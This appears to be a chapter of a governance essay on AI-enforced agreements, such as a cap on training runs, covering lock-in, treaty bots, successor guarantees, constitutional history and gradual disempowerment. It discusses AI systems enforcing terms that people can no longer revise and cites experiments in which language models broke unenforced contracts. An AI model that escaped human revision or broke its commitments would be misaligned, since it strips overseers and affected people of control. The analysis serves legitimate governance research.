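Upgrade keys, expiry dates and standby panels keep the cap on training runs open to revision only as long as the enforcement system responds to them. Lock-in begins when nobody can change the terms. Rulers and founders have often tried to make their arrangements permanent, but they had to rely on other people, who could die, change their minds or change sides. AI systems might not do any of these things, so they could keep enforcing the same terms indefinitely.

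### How an institution might last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues in detail that if AI systems could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution could use them to pursue almost any aim for millions and perhaps trillions of years. One of its examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, so the argument could also apply to a cap on training runs.

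The institution first has to preserve its aim. A text is a poor record of it, because later readers can't ask the founders about cases they never considered. An AI system could discuss hard cases with the founders at length and learn how they would decide new ones. Later generations could start up the stored system and ask it. Digital files can also be copied much more accurately than customs or memories. If each of five copies had a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong there about once in 100,000 times. Keeping the copies on several continents would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

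The AI systems that run the institution must also pursue this aim. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because the systems need not be more capable than people and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive safety methods.

Even well-designed systems might drift from the aim as they learned about a changing world. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the stored original, brief each one differently and compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often and have copies that had learned less check those that had learned more. If an argument kept changing the copies' aims, the institution could prevent them from being exposed to it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophical and technological progress so that no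 unfamiliar questions came up.

Finally, the institution has to survive disruption. Natural disasters are a small danger. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ruining civilization this century, and AI systems with nuclear power could get through years without sunlight. Human opposition has ended far more governments:

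| What has brought down governments | Why it might not work against this institution |
|---|---|
| Foreign invasion | The institution has no foreign rivals |
| The death of a leader | AI systems do not age, and copies can replace any that fail |
| New technology that favors different values | The institution is too far ahead for a new technology to help its opponents enough |
| A coup or revolution | AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, and watch everyone else |

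Removing the threat of coups would matter most, because a ruler whose army and administration consisted of loyal AI systems would no longer depend on human supporters who could turn against him. An end to aging might change less. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age.

"AGI and Lock-in" argues that lock-in is feasible without claiming that it is likely. Few people may want an institution they could never change. The paper also acknowledges that it cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift, and that a worldwide cyberattack might succeed against such a centralized power. It still considers it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it did not meet aliens.

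Most of this depends on an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically, and developers A and B are far from creating one. But Finnveden and colleagues suggest that lock-in could develop gradually. People might build central enforcement of international agreements just to keep themselves safe for a few decades. Once they had built it, extending it for centuries might take few additional resources. No evidence yet shows how likely this is, but the possibility gives A and B a reason to ask what else their enforcement system could be used for.

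### Treaty bots

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that an AI-enforced agreement between two countries could continue indefinitely even if both came to regret it. The countries might create "treaty bots", third-party AI systems that verifiably enforce the agreement, or build the agreement into their own automated militaries. The paper mentions this only briefly, as one of several ways in which values could become fixed.

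Two parties might build an enforcer that they could not dismiss even jointly, because one of them could later be forced to consent. Suppose that A becomes much stronger than B and threatens to attack unless B agrees to end the cap. If joint consent can switch off the bot, B will probably give in and lose the bot's protection just when B needs it. A bot that they could not switch off even jointly would still protect B.

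The bot would also ignore the developers if they had a good reason to end the cap. Suppose new training methods make the cap useless, so each developer gets 8 a year with it and would get 20 without it. Together they would lose 24 a year for as long as the bot worked, and no agreement between them could stop the loss. A court could release them after checking that neither was acting under threat, but the court could then override the bot, and the stronger side could threaten the judges instead.

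Finnveden and colleagues are more hopeful about a similar arrangement. They suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This could solve the commitment problem between rivals, but the enforcer would have to be stronger than the rivals themselves.

### Binding the next system

An AI enforcer also needs successors, since newer models will replace it or help to design its replacement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem in discussing how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action taken now that makes the threatened act impossible later. For example, American AI systems might refuse to help threaten a rival's survival, even if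 the government ordered them to.

A guarantee of this kind is of little use if the system will help build a successor without it. Patell and Guest therefore consider a rule under which system *n* would refuse to help create system *n* + 1 unless the new system had the same guarantee, including the duty to pass it on. If each handover preserved the guarantee with a probability of 99 percent, it would have only about a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 handovers. With two new models a year, 50 handovers would take 25 years.

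Current methods are far from making enforced terms permanent. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A government could also keep a second system secret, or use harmless-looking research from a restricted system to build weapons.

Making the terms permanent would be risky because developers need to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct mistakes, and the rule for successors would be designed to prevent such changes. Patell and Guest also warn that a technique for locking in a good principle, such as respect for other states' sovereignty, could lock in a badly chosen or malicious one. If the adjudicator of the cap misinterpreted "training run" and approved only successors that shared its interpretation, a reliable handover would preserve the mistake.

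Patell and Guest also point out that a promise may not need to last forever to be useful. Rivals might only need to trust it until the strategic situation changes, for instance because they have caught up. With the cap, too, if A needs three years to secure its models, a binding promise from B for those three years may be enough, and a permanent one would mainly add risk.

### What today's contracts can and cannot fix

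A permanent agreement has to control the resources it depends on, withstand every coalition that wants to change it, and pass on its terms correctly from one generation of systems to the next. Existing automatic contracts fall well short:

| Requirement | Blockchain program without an upgrade key | Treaty bot | Worldwide AI institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of resources | Only the deposited money | Only if it has its own chips, electricity and means of force | Yes, by assumption |
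| Resistance to every coalition | No | Doubtful if both parties act together | Yes, except perhaps against aliens |
| Correct copying | Yes for the code, but not for the AI models or oracles it consults | Unsolved | Probably, with resets and cross-checks |

Thousands of computers can keep identical copies of a blockchain program and its records. But the people who run those computers can agree to override the program, as most of Ethereum's operators did after the attack on The DAO.

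Other terms stay in force only because the people who could change them decide it isn't worth it. ETH holders, for example, could have changed Ethereum to unfreeze the Parity wallets but chose not to. Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the future locked in once the range of likely outcomes has become much smaller, whether or not somebody could still change it. The possibility of change still matters to A and B, though, because they may later want to make a change that doesn't seem worthwhile today.

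Suppose a program with no upgrade key and no end date holds a stake of 20 from each of two developers, and leaving an outdated cap would be worth 3 a year to each. Neither would forfeit 20 to be free of the cap for five years, which would be worth 15, but both would to be free of it for ten, which would be worth 30. If the program pays each forfeited stake to the other developer, both can break the cap and swap stakes, so leaving costs them nothing. In either case, the program no longer holds any stakes to enforce the cap with.

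Rules built into chips would be harder to escape because A and B would have to replace the chips, which they might be unable to do if the rules also controlled the factories. A treaty bot with weapons would be even harder to escape. The danger of lock-in therefore depends more on what the enforcer controls than on whether the code allows amendments.

### How long human institutions last

Constitutions are the best-documented human attempt to bind the future. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) studied 792 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2006. Their average lifespan was 17 years. It estimates that half last no more than 18 years and 19 percent reach 50. The average fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since. If the risk of replacement were constant, losing half in 18 years would mean a risk of about 3.8 percent a year.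 To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million.

Constitutions that are easy to amend last much longer. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's procedures to estimate how easy it was to amend. One well above average on this measure had a 70 percent chance of reaching 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one equally far below. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reported Ginsburg and Melton's view that the country's constitution had survived for 200 years largely because it was easy to change, while only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached 100. These figures suggest that flexibility helps institutions last, but they don't show that the founders' intentions last too, since amendments change the original terms.

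Rigid constitutions often fail because a leader who cannot amend them replaces them. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution holds only if citizens and officials join in resisting a leader who breaks it. The written text helps them agree on what counts as a violation, but it cannot make them act. The historical record is weak evidence against AI lock-in because constitutions lapse when people stop enforcing them, and an automatic enforcer would not need those people.

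Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects human dignity and the democratic and federal order in this way, although another article lets the German people adopt a new constitution. The United States Constitution likewise barred amendments to its protection of the slave trade until 1808. Patell and Guest's warning therefore applies to written constitutions as well as to AI.

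Private founders have tried to make their terms last by setting up trusts, in which trustees manage property on those terms. English common law traditionally limited how long most private trusts could tie up property, but charitable trusts could last forever, and some American states now allow perpetual private trusts too. Courts can change a charity's terms when they become impossible to carry out, and can refuse to enforce terms that break the law. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left his fortune to found a school for poor white orphan boys. The school turned away Black children until 1968, when they won admission after a long legal fight. If a program had enforced Girard's will and no court could override it, the school would still be turning them away.

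### Whether the dead may bind the living

In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because the earth belongs to the living. As quoted in Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025), he held that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force". Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) explain in the *Introduction* to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that he took the figure from actuarial tables. By coincidence, their book found that only half of constitutions last longer than 19 years.

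Madison replied that improvements made by the dead, such as the Constitution, create a debt for the living who benefit from them, according to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*. He also argued that people who leave a law in force can be taken to consent to it. Thomas Paine mocked the "vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave" in *Rights of Man* (1791), but he also thought that an old law has authority because the living could repeal it and choose not to.

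This defense of old laws fails for terms that nobody can repeal. If a treaty bot kept enforcing the cap on the signers' grandchildren, the grandchildren's obedience would not be evidence of consent. Gratitude to earlier generations for a safe world might oblige people to keep it safe, but not to keep a 100-unit cap that no longer has anything to do with safety. Jefferson doubted that even a power of repeal was enough, because a minority can often obstruct repeal. A regular expiry date answers this objection better than an amendment procedure does.

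A better argument for permanence is that some limits protect later people's freedom to choose, for example by preventing deadly catastrophes or unshakable dictatorships. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from ever locking in bad values. They favor institutions that can change only through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Perez, writing on Verfassungsblog, would also require those who create a lock-in to consider future generations' interests. This requirement is useful, but those generations cannot object if their ancestors misjudge their interests.

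Somebody still has to decide what counts as a democratic vote. If the American founders had stored an AI system in 1789 to protect their idea of representative government, it might have treated votes for women as a violation. If better-informed copies had come to accept women's suffrage, the less-informed copies checking them might have reported this as drift. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as unwanted ones. A system that uses these methods may therefore be unable to learn that its founders were wrong.

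For the cap, this argument could support a lasting ban on training runs that would cause irreversible catastrophe, and a rule that no enforcer may abolish the power to amend. It does not support fixing the limit at 100 units, because that number is only an estimate of where the danger begins, and later people will have better evidence than A and B did.

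## Whether delegated enforcement takes power away from people

An enforcement system does not have to be permanent to weaken people's influence. Institutions have always needed people to enforce their rules, and the thesis of gradual disempowerment suggests that people lose influence over an institution when it stops needing them. Applied to agreements like the cap on training runs, the argument has four steps:

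1. People influence institutions partly because institutions need their cooperation.
2. Enforcement is one kind of cooperation, and officials, judges and soldiers can refuse to provide it.
3. Machines that enforce rules make this cooperation unnecessary.
4. An agreement to limit how much people hand over to AI would therefore hand over something itself.

### Why institutions need cooperation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of human influence. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because institutions cannot run without their work. For more than a century, about 60 percent of US output has gone to workers, and consumers now account for about 70 percent of spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. States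 have also needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why states extended education and political rights to most of their citizens.

The main evidence offered for what happens when a state does not need its citizens comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. But these countries differ from others in more than their income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established rights can survive a windfall. Norway also still taxes its citizens and depends on their work, so it does not show what would happen to rights in a state that needed almost nobody, and no such state has existed.

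### The power to refuse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government's need for enforcers restrains it in two ways. It cannot treat the people it recruits police and soldiers from too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. The enforcers can also refuse particular orders, alone or together. Judges and officials have a milder form of this power, since they decide how strictly to apply a rule.

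People have also refused to carry out steps in automatic agreements. The UN Secretary-General would not proceed with the snapback of sanctions on Iran in 2020, and the people who run the Sui blockchain's computers refused to process the Cetus thieves' payments in 2025.

Refusal protects people better when more officials can refuse independently. Suppose a penalty has to pass through five officials, any of whom can stop it, and each independently stops 20 percent of unlawful penalties. Together they would stop 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If five copies of one AI model replaced them and always reached the same verdict, the copies would stop only 20 percent, even if the model was as scrupulous as the average official. However, the independent officials would also stop more lawful penalties. If each official and the model wrongly blocked 2 percent of these, the officials would together stop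 about 10 percent, compared with 2 percent for the copies.

Officials are often far from independent, and they are a weak safeguard when they all have the same instructions and the same reasons to keep quiet. Robodebt ran for four years despite an early internal warning that it might be unlawful, and Michigan's investigators let through many false findings of fraud.

Designers can also build refusal into machines. A treaty-following agent would reject an order to break the treaty, and unlike a soldier, it would not risk its career by refusing. But its designers would have to decide beforehand which kinds of orders it should reject, whereas a soldier can also object to a legal order that nobody imagined when the rules were written.

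### What the machine replaces

Kulveit and colleagues discuss enforcers that include police forces and armies. AI could let a government watch far more people, replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, and stop protests before they put pressure on it. A program that holds two stakes does none of these things. If developer A breaks the cap, the program pays out 20 that A deposited voluntarily. Collecting that money under an ordinary contract might take a judge and a court officer, so the program replaces a few people whose refusal to enforce rarely protected the public.

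Other enforcers would take over more from people. If chips stop every run above the limit, data center engineers can no longer decide that one is justified. A treaty bot with its own weapons would do the work of soldiers. The argument about lost influence therefore applies more strongly to an enforcer that can use force or cut off essential services than to one that can only release a deposit.

Competition also puts less pressure on a shared enforcer than on the companies it supervises. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to give up close human oversight because those that keep it will fall behind. But if companies A and B both wait three weeks for the same human panel, neither falls behind the other. They can accept a slow ruling unless an outsider is racing them or a breach could do lasting harm within those three weeks.

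### An agreement to keep people involved

Suppose that instead of capping computing power, A and B promised to keep people in charge of their research by having a person approve every experiment, and that each ran 50,000 experiments a day. A developer could cheat by having employees approve whatever an AI system recommended without reading it. If each approval took ten minutes to check, one developer's approvals would require more than 1,000 inspectors. An AI auditor could easily check them all, but it would then be deciding what counted as a real human decision.

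This is the irony in the argument's last step, but A and B could avoid it here by having eleven inspectors check a random sample of 500 approvals a day. If 1 percent of all approvals were fake, the sample would contain at least one fake on more than 99 percent of days. The inspectors would still have to recognize the fakes, but a large stake could make up for the ones they missed. People can therefore enforce some very large agreements by sampling. Machines are harder to do without when a single breach matters, as with one oversized training run, or when the evidence is too technical for people to judge.

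### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not prevent disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this on the online forum LessWrong. He expects people to ask aligned systems what a proposed institution would lead to, and to choose a different one if the answer is that they would lose all control. He thinks this would mostly work without coordination, because shareholders and politicians want to keep their own power and can each act to protect it. But he allows that problems that only coordination can solve might be different.

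Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, answered that even "fully-aligned personal AI representatives" might not solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. He said he was uncertain, and that the answer depended on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined small states in an arms race, each with a very capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also enter a commitment race, or the less sophisticated ones might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave their states powerless.

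In his other analogy, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have loyal human representatives. The representatives see the danger but cannot create wealth as fast as people who work only for themselves. Companies bid for the land and the government taxes it until even the monkeys with investments have to sell. The analogy assumes that unaligned competitors already exist and grow faster, which is part of what Greenblatt disputes.

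Advice alone would not change the cap's payoffs. An honest adviser would tell A what it already knows, that it gets 32 if it breaks the cap while B keeps it. The adviser would help if it could design an arrangement that made compliance profitable and cost less than the 24 a year that the cap is worth to A and B together. Duvenaud also thinks much depends on the cost of coordination. People might be fine if that cost is low, but if it is high, they might see the trap and walk into it anyway.

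Experiments on contracts between language models give some support to both sides. Binding contracts greatly raised cooperation among the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, and a newer model did much better with these contracts than an older one. But when Sajja and colleagues told newer models to maximize their own returns, the models often broke unenforced contracts. Smarter agents may therefore be better both at using enforcement and at exploiting its absence, which would make a good enforcer more valuable.

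Equally capable AI representatives might also fail to give people equal influence. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Jan Kulveit points out that a corporation can design its AI systems to share information and follow one strategy. Systems that represent a million people must reconcile a million sets of goals. The public has an interest in how strictly A and B enforce the cap, but even if everyone had an excellent AI lawyer, people would struggle to act as a single party when bargaining with A and B.

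John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argued on LessWrong that corrigibility would solve the problem. Corrigibility usually means that an AI system lets people correct it, but Wentworth means the stronger property of acting as a part of the user, more like a pair of artificial legs than like bearers carrying the user in a chair. He acknowledged that this was a concept and far from a technical plan. Such a system would keep A in control of A's own actions. But it would also help A break the cap if A wanted to, so it could not hold A to a promise. A and B need an enforcer that obeys them when they agree and can refuse either of them when they disagree.

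### Who would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI has to be a loss. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do better on all three. It might even increase people's effective control by getting them more of what they want, so keeping decisions with people could be a grave mistake. He compares letting people make the big decisions in a world with such AI to letting a ten-year-old make them now.

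This argument is persuasive for tasks in which people agree on the aim and mainly need accuracy, such as adding up the computing power used in a training run. It is less persuasive for refusing orders, which is most valuable when the people giving them want something bad. A police force of AI systems perfectly aligned with a cruel government would carry out its orders more reliably than human officers would. Davidson accepts that it matters whose interests an AI system represents, and suggests giving everyone a system that represents their political interests.

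Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI systems did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned them. The heads of governments and leading AI companies could get truthful advice and would be few enough to coordinate. He guesses that if people solved alignment, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

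Concentration of power is the more immediate concern with automatic enforcement. The cap could work exactly as the executives of A and B intended while engineers, officials and the public lost their chances to object. The executives might not notice any loss of control, because they would still have authority over the enforcer.

Davidson expects these changes to be gradual enough for people to understand the problem and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it, even though people interpret what is happening to them, organize and resist. Jedlička adds that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious conflict before it arrives, and cites the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to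 go through.

This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. But much resistance works by withholding labor or refusing orders, and automation weakens both. So people who want to limit what an enforcer may do are more likely to succeed while it still needs them.

### The case for delegating one thing

Refusing to delegate enforcement could also reduce people's influence, because the alternative may be unrestrained competition. Suppose that keeping people in charge of its research slows each developer down and lowers its payoff by 10 a year. In a race, each developer gets only 8, so it would end up with a loss of 2. With the cap and a stake, each gets 18 on average, so it could keep people in charge and still have 8. Delegating one narrow task to a machine could therefore let developers keep people in charge of many others.

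A narrow enforcer would not make keeping people in research the most profitable choice, because each developer would still save 10 by removing them. To prevent this, A and B might need another promise and a way to enforce it, and giving the job to the system they already had would be cheap. After a dozen such additions, the enforcer would no longer be narrow, even if each one was sensible. The case for a narrow enforcer therefore depends on rules that limit what it can be used to enforce.

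### Lessons from administrative law

Governments have long delegated power to bodies that know more than their overseers. Legislatures create agencies to regulate matters such as medicines and pollution, and the agencies can drift from their purpose or come under the influence of the industries they regulate. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on the American law that governs such agencies to suggest when people should delegate decisions to AI and how they could keep control.

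Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. A and B could likewise let the adjudicator decide whether two stages of training count as one run, but not whether an entirely new method is exempt. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, might always need human designers or close human instruction.

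Letting an agency interpret its own mandate is particularly dangerous. For 40 years after the 1984 *Chevron* case, American courts often deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine in 2024 because, in Caputo's account, it gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight. An AI adjudicator would have the same advantage if it could decide the limits of its own authority. A and B should leave that question to a human panel, even if the adjudicator decides everything else.

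Courts can supervise an agency even if they can't judge whether it made the best decision. They check whether it considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification invented afterwards. Caputo wants similar requirements for AI systems and thinks techniques for examining a model's internal workings could eventually reveal more than courts can learn about human officials. Until then, A and B can more easily check the procedure, for example whether the adjudicator read B's evidence.

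American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Caputo would require AI systems that make governance decisions to consider and answer human comments. Outsiders would then have a say in the cap, as A and B already do, but not a vote. A or B could also flood the process with AI-written comments, so the panel would still need to judge which objections mattered.

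None of this rules out relying on a more capable system. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system researches and proposes the threshold at which a developer must thoroughly evaluate a model's risks, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. A and B could set their 100-unit limit this way.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the comparison with American agencies is weakest for parties in rival countries. The agencies depend on Congress for money and authority, and their staff generally obey court orders. If A and B are in rival countries, they have no common legislature or court. They could make the enforcer partly dependent on people by letting it issue penalties only if a human panel signed an authorization every month. The panel could then refuse, as officials can. As with an emergency pause, a refusal should freeze both stakes instead of returning them.

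### How dependence grows

The panel's refusal means little if nobody can do the enforcer's job in its place. People can reach that point without ever choosing it.

People may lose the skill to judge disputes even before AI can take over the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop developing skills that they expect AI to take over. They present this as a likely mechanism, but have not measured it. Suppose that 20 people can judge disputes about the cap, two retire each year, and young experts choose other careers because they expect the AI adjudicator to take all the work. After five years, only ten are left. If training a replacement takes five years and begins only then, the last original experts will retire just as the first replacement is ready. A and B could guard against this by paying the panel to train new members.

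An agreement may become too complex for even skilled people to apply. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could make law so complex that people struggle to deal with it directly. They compare a culture accessible only through AI to a legal system accessible only through lawyers. If an AI system expanded the cap to 5,000 pages, a panel member reading 30 pages an hour would need more than four working weeks to read it once. The system might apply those pages more precisely than people could apply 50, but A and B could then not replace the system without also replacing their agreement. To prevent this, they could require every amendment to leave the terms short enough for the panel to apply without AI.

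A and B also depend on the model's supplier, which can change the model or stop offering it. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes legally requiring AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models. These companies could then adapt the models to different users' interests without the security risks of publishing them. A and B could hire one such company to prepare their adjudicator and switch to another if they lost trust in the first. This would weaken the supplier's control over the adjudicator's behavior, but the supplier would still own the underlying model, and each additional company with access could tamper with it.

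Public ownership of the model might not prevent a struggle over its instructions. Duvenaud imagines a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI system. Some people want its founding instructions to put world peace first, while others want them to favor the country's own interests. The resulting instructions are muddled, and factions keep trying to edit them. The system never achieves global cooperation and instead promotes the growth of one power structure, permanently marginalizing everyone else. The right to edit the instructions of the cap's adjudicator amounts to an upgrade key, and factions could struggle over it in a similar way.

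### Who holds each function

How much power people keep depends mostly on whether they can revise the terms, because whoever can do that can take back the other functions. It also depends on whether people carry out the consequences, since they can refuse. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator leaves both powers with people and automates much of the work in between. A treaty bot would find the facts, judge them and carry out the penalty itself, and the states might be unable to take back any of these functions.

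| System | Writing the terms | Finding the facts | Judging the facts | Carrying out the consequence | Revising the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract with upgrade keys | The parties and their programmers | An oracle, which may be a person or a machine | The program, or an adjudicator that the parties name | The program | The keyholders |
| AI Arbitrator | The parties | The AI system summarizes the evidence, and a human arbitrator decides | The AI system drafts the award, and a human arbitrator issues it | The losing party, or a court if it refuses | The parties together |
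| Proof-carrying contract | The parties, who also choose the AI expert | The tools' records and the AI expert | The proof checker | The Airlock, by blocking or performing the action | The parties, in a new contract after the old one ends |
| Treaty-following agents | The states | Each state's own agents | Each state's own agents, ideally with human experts to settle disputed meanings | The agents, by refusing forbidden orders | The states together |
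| Treaty bot | The states | The bot | The bot | The bot | The states together, or nobody if they cannot dismiss the bot |
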